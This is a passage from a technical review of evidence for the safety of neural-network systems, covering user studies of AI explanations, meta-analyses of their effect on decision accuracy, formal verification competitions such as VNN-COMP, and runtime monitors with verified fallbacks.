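The two researchers tested the system on doctors diagnosing synthetic patients and on lay people answering school science questions. They added up the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance in cases where the user had first disagreed with the AI. When users' trust was low, the arguments for the AI's answer reduced this total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task, and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, the counter-arguments reduced the total by 19% to 36% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing doctors the supporting argument every time made them less accurate.

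These gains are among the largest reported for explanations, and they show that timing matters. They are not evidence for the value of faithfulness, though. The AI in most of the experiments was a simulation that picked right or wrong answers at random, and the language model GPT-4o wrote the arguments separately, so there was no reasoning for the explanations to be faithful to. The explanations worked as arguments about the case, and a 10-second pause with no argument also reduced over-reliance among lay people who trusted the AI highly.

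The gains may be hard to reproduce in a hospital. Each condition had only 20 doctors, all recruited online, and the one experiment with a real language model used lay people. Doctors also rarely learn the correct diagnosis right after each case, and they are unlikely to stop and rate their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the course of the interaction instead. Their best estimate correlated only about 0.5 with the trust users reported, and none of their methods reliably identified the moments of high or low trust.

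### Judging whether a model is fit for release

A developer who reviews a model before release has to judge whether it is acceptable for all the inputs it will receive in use, which is nearly the same judgement a safety case has to support. If the developer wrongly approves the model, its defects reach every clinician who uses it, whereas a clinician who wrongly accepts a diagnosis harms one patient. The developer also has time, access to the training data and the means to test a suspicion. If explanations can contribute to assurance through human judgement, developer review is probably the most promising place for them to do so.

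It is also a harder judgement than the clinician's, because approving a model implies that no serious defect remains in it.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two ways to test this kind of judgement, both of which Ribeiro and colleagues used for LIME. In one, people see the predictions of a model with a known bug, with or without explanations, and say whether they would trust the model and what it is doing wrong. In the other, they choose between two models with similar test scores, only one of which has the bug. The second design prevents reviewers from doing well just by distrusting everything.

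### Data scientists with standard tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for faults in a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The team had planted the faults, basing them on problems that six other data scientists had described from their daily work. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as careless handling of missing values can do. This made the model's predictions spike at 38.

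Some of the data scientists used SHAP. The others used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so the spike is plainly visible in the curve for age. On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Only four of the 11 remarked on age, although the researchers asked them about it directly and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. The data scientists nevertheless rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

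At least one participant found each problem, so a company could catch more of them by using several reviewers. If three people reviewed the model independently and each had a 4 in 11 chance of noticing the spike, the chance that at least one of them would notice it is 1 − (7/11)³, or 74%. Only one participant found the duplicate names for the same type of employer, and the same calculation gives three reviewers a 25% chance of catching that problem. Colleagues share training and habits, so the chance that at least one of them would notice a problem is probably lower than these figures.

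Kaur's team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same model and plots. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness highly. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in the explanation of a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand them at all.

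Some participants did use the tools well. One rightly asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Those who had the readable model read its plots more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and were more suspicious of the model when the names were wrong. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, at least for tabular data.

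The survey had no comparison group without an interpretability tool, so it can't show that the tools made anyone too willing to deploy the model. The same people might have approved it based on its accuracy figure alone.

### Testers who had to approve an image classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested the decision to release a model more directly by asking 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image.

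One model was sound and the others had various defects. Testers firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, and also rejected a model with random weights in its top layer. They rejected both because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they seldom mentioned the maps. Anyone who knows dog breeds could have rejected these models without seeing the maps.

The model that had learned to rely on the background was the important case, because a model with this kind of defect can still make correct predictions. Computational tests in the same paper had confirmed that saliency maps can expose a planted background. For each method, most testers said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the defective model's median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the sound model. With integrated gradients,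 the median was 3 for both models. Some testers still recommended the defective model for sale.

It would be misleading to call this a complete failure.

The drop from 4 to 2 suggests that two of the three methods helped testers doubt the defective model. But every tester saw a map, so we don't know how they would have judged that model from its predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues also suggest that people might rely more on the maps in a task where they can't judge the labels themselves. People who have to approve a specialised medical model are usually in that position, and their greater reliance on the maps would make a misleading map more dangerous and a good one more useful.

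DARPA's result on sabotaged image classifiers was a clearer success. That result and the data scientists' discovery of the age spike are reasonable evidence that explanations help some reviewers find some defects. How often they help is much less certain, partly because experienced developers are hard to recruit for studies. Kaur's team observed only 11, and in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), seven data scientists tried a tool for editing readable models.

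The experimenters also knew what was wrong with each model because they had planted the faults, so they could count the ones that people missed. A developer who finds two faults in a real model doesn't know how many remain. A company could test its reviewers on planted faults, much as Zhou and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods. On such a test, Kaur's data scientists would have scored about 42%, even though their own colleagues had described the problems as common.

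## Meta-analyses of the user studies

The experiments with crowd workers, doctors and developers had conflicting results, and most were too small to detect a modest benefit. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The most recent estimate of how explanations affect accuracy is small and positive, but researchers disagree about how far to trust it. Accuracy is also only part of what a safety case needs.

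### How to read a pooled effect

An experiment on beer reviews and one on brain scans differ in difficulty, so their raw accuracy gains aren't directly comparable. Meta-analysts therefore convert each result into a standardised mean difference:

effect = (mean score with explanations − mean score without) / standard deviation of participants' scores.

If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.09 is a gain of about 0.9 percentage points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The meta-analyses of accuracy described here use Hedges' g, a version of this measure that corrects for slight overestimation in small samples.

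A pooled effect doesn't convert into an exact number of points, because each study's gain is divided by the standard deviation of its scores. In the data that Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) collected for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a gain of six points in judging the fat content of meals counts as 0.50, while a gain of five points in choosing insulin doses counts as 0.59, because scores on the insulin task varied less.

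An effect of 0.09 also means that a randomly chosen person with explanations outscores a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, if scores follow a bell curve. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. Bansal and colleagues had around 100 per group, so if the true effect is about 0.09, they were unlikely to find a significant gain.

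### From nine articles to 27

Schemmer and colleagues found only nine articles that they could combine. In 11 comparisons with AI-only support, explanations had an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The gain was not statistically significant, but the interval is too wide to rule out a useful one. They also estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, or from about six points worse to seven points better on a scale with a standard deviation of 10.

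Some of the 11 comparisons didn't test explanations in the usual sense. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, and the most heavily weighted comparison tested such a display.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied a stricter test by asking whether people working with AI did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. It pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). This shortfall did not differ significantly between experiments with explanations (0.25) and those without (0.21).

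The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is weaker evidence about explanations than its many experiments would make it seem. It largely compares experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that researchers might focus less on explanations and study how to divide work between people and AI.

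Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was more accurate. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. These results are a problem for human oversight, because developers have most reason to deploy an AI where it outperforms people.

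*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) gives the most direct estimate, covering 33 studies from 27 articles. All measured accuracy on classification tasks and assigned different people to different conditions. Compared with no support, an AI with explanations improved performance by 0.52 (interval 0.28 to 0.76) across about 4,600 participants. Compared with AI support without explanations, it improved performance by 0.09 across about 7,700 participants. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, so subtracting one from the other is only a rough guide, but most of the benefit evidently comes from the AI's predictions.

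Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials. Common problems were unclear random assignment, participants excluded after assignment, and no published analysis plan.

| Comparison with AI-only support | Effect of explanations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
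| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The effect grows with the risk of bias, and the differences between the three risk levels are statistically significant. But only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, and leaving them out lowers the estimate just from 0.09 to 0.07. The first estimate is statistically significant and the second is not, but this matters little because both are compatible with an average gain somewhere between nothing and a point and a half of accuracy. Haag was also fairly lenient, rating a study as low-risk if its only problem was the missing plan.

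Feature attributions had a significant effect on their own, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the data give no good reason to prefer attributions over the other two.

The results look more like a small effect in nearly every setting, with a few exceptions, than a mixture of large successes and large failures. Without the five most unusual results, the average stays at 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappears. The average may still hide settings in which explanations work well. Haag thinks the benefit depends on how well an explanation fits the task, which would explain why hard mazes gave a better result than beer reviews. A developer who believes that a product is one of the exceptions would have to show it with an experiment on that product.

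### Would feedback make explanations useful?

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In the typical study that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or feedback on whether they were right. A doctor who sees a heat map highlight the edge of an X-ray may not know what that means. If the doctor sees the correct diagnosis after each case, they may learn that the AI is often wrong when it produces such a map.

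Berger and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded which experiments gave feedback on outcomes. They again compared people using AI with either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better. With explanations but no feedback, the effect was −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was +0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The pattern held when the team adjusted for other features of the experiments, one at a time.

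The positive figure would mean that people and AI together did better than either alone. It doesn't measure what explanations add to a prediction, so it isn't comparable with Haag's 0.09. It also rests on little evidence, since only ten of the 74 papers had any conditions with feedback and none assigned feedback at random. According to Berger and colleagues' list, only four of the ten tested explanations.

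Two of those four are the papers by Bansal and colleagues and by Alufaisan and colleagues. Their participants had feedback but were not significantly more accurate with explanations than without, so feedback doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. In Bansal's experiments, people and the AI were also about equally accurate, which makes it easier for the two together to be more accurate than either alone.

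Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. A straightforward experiment would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. The effect of feedback deserves a test because the trust-adjusting system described earlier achieved its large gains while telling users the right answer after every decision.

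In practice, a radiologist may learn a biopsy result weeks later or never. If an AI rarely makes mistakes, even prompt feedback gives its users few mistakes to learn from. A hospital could instead train staff on past cases that include plenty of known errors, and a safety case could report how many errors they caught afterwards. The safety case would still need evidence that staff keep catching errors once errors become rare.

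### Whether participants had enough information

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, raise a different objection to what researchers conclude when people follow bad advice. They argue that an experiment can show flawed judgement only if participants had enough information to work out the best choice. Participants need to know the options and how researchers will score their choices, and be able to estimate how likely each outcome is. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, but only ten of those gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

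One of their examples is an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. In a simplified version, the AI is right 80% of the time, for delayed and punctual flights alike, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80%, and a sensible person doesn't book. If only one flight in ten is late, then out of 100 flights the AI predicts delays for eight late ones and 18 punctual ones. A flight with a predicted delay then has an 8/26, or 31%, chance of being late, and the better choice is to book.

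Participants who don't know how common delays are can't tell which situation they are in. If they follow the AI and it is wrong, the researchers may still record this as over-reliance.

This objection is a good reason to distrust claims that people are irrational about AI. It matters less for the pooled comparisons, because random assignment left people with and without explanations equally uninformed. But the results might not carry over to professionals, who often know how common a disease or a fault is.

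It also suggests that some users need information about the AI's track record more than they need explanations. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, people who learned the AI's accuracy were better at telling when to follow it than people who saw heat maps.

### Accuracy, reliance and trust

Haag and Schemmer and colleagues pooled the share of decisions that people got right. That share can rise while people accept more wrong advice, as in the earlier example of 100 decisions, so a pooled gain of about one point doesn't show that people catch more errors.

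How often people follow the AI doesn't determine how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They score 100% if they follow it exactly when it is right, but 33.3% if they reject only right answers.

A meta-analysis of how many errors people catch would be far more useful for safety, but the field has not settled on a measure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and eight under-reliance. Nine reported "relative self-reliance", which is how often people who start with the right answer keep it after receiving wrong advice. This measure leaves out cases in which the person and the AI start with the same mistake, which are especially dangerous because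 there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

The reviewed studies provide little evidence that the usual explanations improve reliance. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on features or examples among the methods that had no effect, while slowing people down or giving them a second opinion helped. Only two of the 22 studies used participants with relevant expertise.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. If explanations raise trust noticeably and accuracy hardly at all, some of the extra trust is probably unearned. This inference is tentative because the analyses cover different studies, but it fits the experiments in which explanations made people accept more wrong advice.

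### Why an average cannot limit severe errors

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. A safety case has to give particular attention to the mistakes that could kill someone, which may be a tiny share of the total. Consider 10,000 decisions in which explanations raise accuracy from 90% to 90.9%, with these invented numbers of errors:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 990 | 880 |
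| Severe errors | 10 | 30 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 910 |

Accuracy has improved by 0.9 points, but severe errors have tripled, from 10 to 30 in 10,000. If a severe error does 1,000 times as much harm as a minor one, total harm has risen from 10,990 units to 30,880. Accuracy could also have improved by the same amount with no severe errors at all. The accuracy figure shows only that severe errors can't exceed the total of 910 errors in 10,000, which is useless if the safety case allows one in 10,000.

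The biased pneumonia model in the hospital experiment shows how an average can hide harm in practice, because its extra errors would all fall on patients aged 80 or over.

Adding participants to a meta-analysis does not make up for a small number of test cases. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments used as few as 15 distinct images, and that their weighting accounts for variation among participants but not for differences in the number of cases. A thousand people judging the same 15 images can give a precise estimate of how people handle those images, but if none of the images could lead to a severe error, the estimate contains no information about severe errors. Estimating how often rare failures occur requires testing many more cases drawn from the conditions of use.

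The average gain from explanations, whether near zero or larger, doesn't show whether they help users catch severe errors. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point in favour of human involvement. In radiology or bail decisions, they argue, it may be worth keeping a person in the process even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided that the person prevents some of the rare and very harmful mistakes. They recommend measures that weight errors by their expected harm. A developer who wanted credit for explanations in a safety case could list the severe errors in advance, include enough of them in an experiment, and count how many of them users catch with and without explanations.

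## Formal verification of neural networks

An average over test cases cannot rule out a rare, severe failure. Formal verification can in principle, because it is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of permitted outputs S, the proof establishes that

f(x) is in S for every x in X.

Formal verification does not require anyone to understand the network. A trained network is a long calculation made of simple arithmetic, and a solver can analyze that arithmetic even if no weight corresponds to a requirement. Opacity therefore does not prevent a proof, although it rules out most code reviews. The main technical obstacle is the amount of computation.

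### Bounds and case splits

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 0.5. There are infinitely many possible inputs, so tests alone can't establish this.

The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ lies between 0 and 2, so y lies between −2 and 1. This proves that y ≤ 1 but not that y ≤ 0.5. The bound is loose because it pairs the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which can't occur together. When h₁ is 1, x₁ must be 1 and x₂ must be 0, so h₂ is also 1.

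A better method keeps formulas instead of ranges. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₂ simply equals it. Therefore

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂,

which is at most 0.5. This proves the specification.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y = −2x₂. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = −(x₁ + x₂). In both cases y ≤ 0, and y reaches 0 when both inputs are 0.

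Only h₁ needed a split, because the sign of x₁ + x₂ never changes. Each additional unit whose sign can change may double the number of cases, so ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical tools therefore use good bounds to show that many units never change sign, or to settle a large group of cases at once.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

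*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Its case study was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 networks advise the aircraft how to turn. Each network has 300 units in six layers and uses five inputs describing the state of the aircraft to score five possible turn advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

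These inputs have a physical meaning, so engineers could write specifications for them. A property sets a range for each input (for example, another aircraft is close and approaching from the left) and restricts the outputs.

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that everything in such a network except its activation functions is linear, and that solvers handle linear constraints easily. Reluplex looks for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes, lets them be temporarily inconsistent.

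In the small example above, a search for y > 0.5 might start with x₁ = x₂ = 0, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. These values satisfy all the linear constraints, but h₁ should be ReLU(0), which is 0. The solver tries to repair the mismatch and splits the unit into two cases only if it has to. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample, which proves the property. *DeepSafe* (2017) calls the procedure sound, meaning that its proofs are correct, and complete, meaning that it always finds either a proof or a counterexample given enough time.

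The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The standard set now has 186 checks: four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. In the 2026 competition, three tools completed all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the prototype networks violated the requirement in about a quarter of the checks. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement since 2017, but this problem is now essentially solved.

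### What tools could verify in 2026

The competition has run every year since 2020. Researchers submit tools, and the organisers run them on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each check. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. It combines straight-line bounds like the one above with case splits, and runs on graphics processors. In 2025 it solved 2,575 of the 2,699 checks in the main track, or 95% (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373, or 94%. The 2026 set was broader, so the small drop doesn't mean the tool got worse.

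The overall percentage is slightly inflated because nearly a third of the 2026 checks concerned two tiny sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Without them, its share falls to 91%. Results also varied greatly from task to task.

| Task | Parameters per network | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Output limits for ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
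| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Includes limits on the estimate for given sensor ranges | 62 of 62 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to pixels | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after a change of up to 1/255 in each pixel value | 123 of 200 |

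The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and their test excluded easy cases. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer possible inputs to cover. Even VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, is much smaller than large language models, which have many billions of parameters.

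A solved check may also show that the network violates the property. For the traffic signs, all 36 results were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. The two most accurate of the three networks identify about 95% and 96% of German signs correctly, so ordinary test accuracy was a poor guide to this weakness.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses bounds and a search for counterexamples but no case splits, solved 46% of the main track. Solving much of the rest depends on splitting cases efficiently.

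### Wrong proofs and how to catch them

A verification method can be sound on paper while the program that implements it has bugs. Even if the program has no bugs, its proof may not hold for the deployed network, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Kaulen's team found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another.

The number of wrong answers in 2025 was hard to determine because it depended on how strictly counterexamples were checked. The organisers counted seven when they required counterexamples to violate the property exactly, and 58 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. These totals exclude SobolBox, whose "proofs" rest on sampling and whose developer calls them unsound. On one set of 200 image-classification checks, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so their answers must conflict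 on at least 19 checks. NNV had no wrong answers under the exact rule and 19 under the tolerant one. Its developers say that its method for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may partly explain the conflicts.

In 2026 the competition's organisers marked as incorrect one answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from a new tool called Agate. Some of these were missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT's total is more worrying because the tool came fourth that year and second the year before.

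A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. The organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For the vision transformers in the table, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks and received full marks, while the next best tool reported proofs for 123. ACT may have found a much better method, or some of its proofs may be wrong. Nobody can tell which from this test, because its designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples.

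One remedy is to include questions with known answers. Some of the competition's networks encode logic puzzles whose solutions the organisers know, and others contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. A stronger remedy is for each tool to output its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues make this a long-term goal for the competition. Checkable proofs would also make it less important who wrote the tool. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 checks and had no incorrect answers in the main track.

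### Why proofs appealed to assurance engineers

Verification gives engineers who have to argue that a system is safe three things that explanations had not. A proof covers every input in the stated set, whereas SMIRK's 209,000 test images cover only 209,000 inputs. If the property is false, the solver may return an input that violates it, which a developer can reproduce and add to the tests. A sceptical reviewer can run a second tool on the same network and property without relying on the first team's judgement.

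Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied the competition's networks for predicting the remaining life of parts because it hoped to bring verification researchers and the aviation industry together. The properties to be checked are close to what an engineer would want to know. Some require the estimate to stay within an expected range for given sensor readings, and others require it to change in the right direction when an input changes. The best tools settled all 62 checks, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme also relied on proofs for part of its design-time evidence.

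The sensor readings in this example are named quantities with sensible ranges. A camera image is much less convenient.

### Nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels

No one can prove that a network detects every pedestrian, because there is no specification for a pedestrian, the same gap that causes a problem under ISO 26262. The proof would need a mathematical description of every image that contains a pedestrian, and anyone who had that description could use it as the detector instead of the network.

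Researchers usually prove a narrower property called local robustness. They take an image with a known label and show that the network still gives it that label if each pixel changes by at most a small amount. This property is easy to state formally, but it covers only images nearly identical to the original. A proof for one photograph of a pedestrian doesn't cover a pedestrian in a different pose or coat.

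The changes are also tiny compared with what a vehicle or robot encounters. One set of checks in the competition covers shifts of a robot's camera as small as a hundredth of a millimetre and turns as small as 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of these 100 checks, but an ordinary bump in the floor would move the camera much further. Rain, glare and unfamiliar clothing are more plausible causes of a missed pedestrian than a tiny change in every pixel.

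Networks can be trained to be provably robust to larger changes, but they become less accurate. Researchers trained the same kind of small network on the same image dataset for two sizes of change. When trained for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, the network classified 83.5% of the original images correctly, and a solver could prove it robust on 66.0% of images. For changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A car maker would be unlikely to accept that loss of accuracy to protect against a hazard that may be rare on the road.

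Local robustness still has some value. A network that classifies a traffic sign differently after a slight change in the pixels has a defect that an attacker could exploit. The counterexamples are real inputs to the network, even if no camera would ever produce them. For safety assurance, a counterexample is a good reason to investigate, but a successful proof gives little evidence of how the network will behave on the street.

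The sentence classifiers have a similar problem. The researchers used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then generated variations with the same meaning and drew a box around the results. They checked whether a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. 662 of the 1,080 checks failed, though some of the violations may be at points that correspond to no actual sentence. Where a check succeeds, the proof applies only inside the box, and a new paraphrase could fall outside it. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that supplies its input.

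Describing images indirectly partly avoids the specification problem. In another group of checks, one network generates a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. Verification tools treat the two as a single network and check that the estimate stays close to the input distance. This is much nearer to a real requirement than a limit on pixel changes. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 checks. However, the proofs hold only for scenes the first network can generate, so someone still has to show by testing that these resemble what the camera will record.

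### From a network to a system

A proof about a network may not show that the system containing it is safe. Suppose an engineer proves that a network's estimate of an aircraft's position on a taxiway is never wrong by more than a metre. If the estimate is always a metre too far to the left, the controller may keep correcting to the right until the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Conversely, SMIRK can miss a pedestrian in one frame and still brake in time. The consequences of an error depend on the controller, the vehicle and earlier errors.

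Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore start from the system. Their example is an aircraft that taxis with a camera and a neural network, much like the one in the Assured Autonomy example described earlier. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, which divides a proof into two parts:

1. If the camera and network satisfy an assumption A, the controller and aircraft together stay on the taxiway.
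2. The camera and network satisfy A.

If both are true, the whole system stays on the taxiway.

For the first part, the team models the controller and the aircraft's movements as a finite set of states and steps. It first checks that the aircraft would be safe if the network were always right, which exposes errors in the controller. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states to find the weakest sufficient A, which excludes no more of the network's behaviour than safety requires. For instance, if the aircraft is at the left edge of the taxiway, A might rule out a report that it is on the right, because the controller would then steer it further left. Wrongly reporting that it is near the centre might be harmless.

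This largely avoids the question of what images look like. Engineers need to know which mistakes the rest of the system can tolerate, and they can often work that out. SMIRK's developers did something similar by hand when they restricted repeated misses. The approach produces a specification for the network's outputs that developers can also use in training and testing.

The second part remains unproved. Păsăreanu's team considers a proof infeasible because nobody can model the camera, the weather and a large network precisely enough. The team proposes checking A while the aircraft is moving instead. But A refers to the aircraft's true position, which the network is meant to estimate. A monitor with access only to the network's estimates has to be stricter, and will sometimes flag a harmless sequence. The team therefore uses the network's measured error rates to estimate how often the monitor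 would flag a sequence.

The first part depends on how accurately it models the aircraft. If ice makes the aircraft slide in a way the model doesn't allow, the proof no longer applies, however well the network performs.

### Monitors with a verified fallback

Monitors can also check for failures of this kind. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) first prove that a system is safe under a list of assumptions, such as those about sensor noise and vehicle dynamics. A separate monitor for each assumption then estimates the probability that it currently holds, and a formula combines the estimates. If the proof needs two assumptions, with probabilities of 95% and 90%, multiplying them gives 85.5% confidence that the proof applies. The product is exact if the assumptions are independent, and too low if they tend to fail together.

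In simulations of a car climbing a hill and of an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual ones did. But the method works only if the assumptions are realistic. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that if someone verified a system only for noiseless sensors, its monitor would raise the alarm almost constantly.

An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safe. One long-established way to provide this is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes. An unverified complex component controls the system in normal conditions. When the system approaches the limits of safe operation, a decision module hands control to a simpler, verified fallback. Engineers need to prove that the fallback is safe and that the switch happens early enough, but they don't need to prove anything about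 the complex component.

Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that sells automation built on this pattern, so they aren't neutral about it. But they are right that a monitor needs information independent of the network. The network's confidence in its own output is not an adequate check, because it can be high even when the output is wrong in conditions its training didn't cover.

This arrangement is the best answer to the objection that large networks cannot be formally verified, but it suits some systems better than others. A taxiing aircraft can stop when its monitor registers uncertainty, but a car that brakes hard in the same situation may be hit from behind, which is why SMIRK's developers limited false alarms. And if the camera is the only sensor that can detect a pedestrian, a monitor may have no independent way to detect that the network has missed one.

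### Proofs written by AI

The monitor, the switch and the fallback are mostly ordinary software, and proofs about ordinary software are becoming much easier to produce. Experts once spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system. AI models can now write proofs of this kind, and a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the model.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply the missing specifications, though. An engineer can require that a program never crash with a memory error without knowing much about what the program is for. To write a requirement for detecting pedestrians, the engineer has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, in which conditions the system must detect one, and how many misses the rest of the car can tolerate. AI may help engineers draft answers to these questions, but a proof checker can't determine whether the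 resulting requirement is the right one.

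## Testing and operating records

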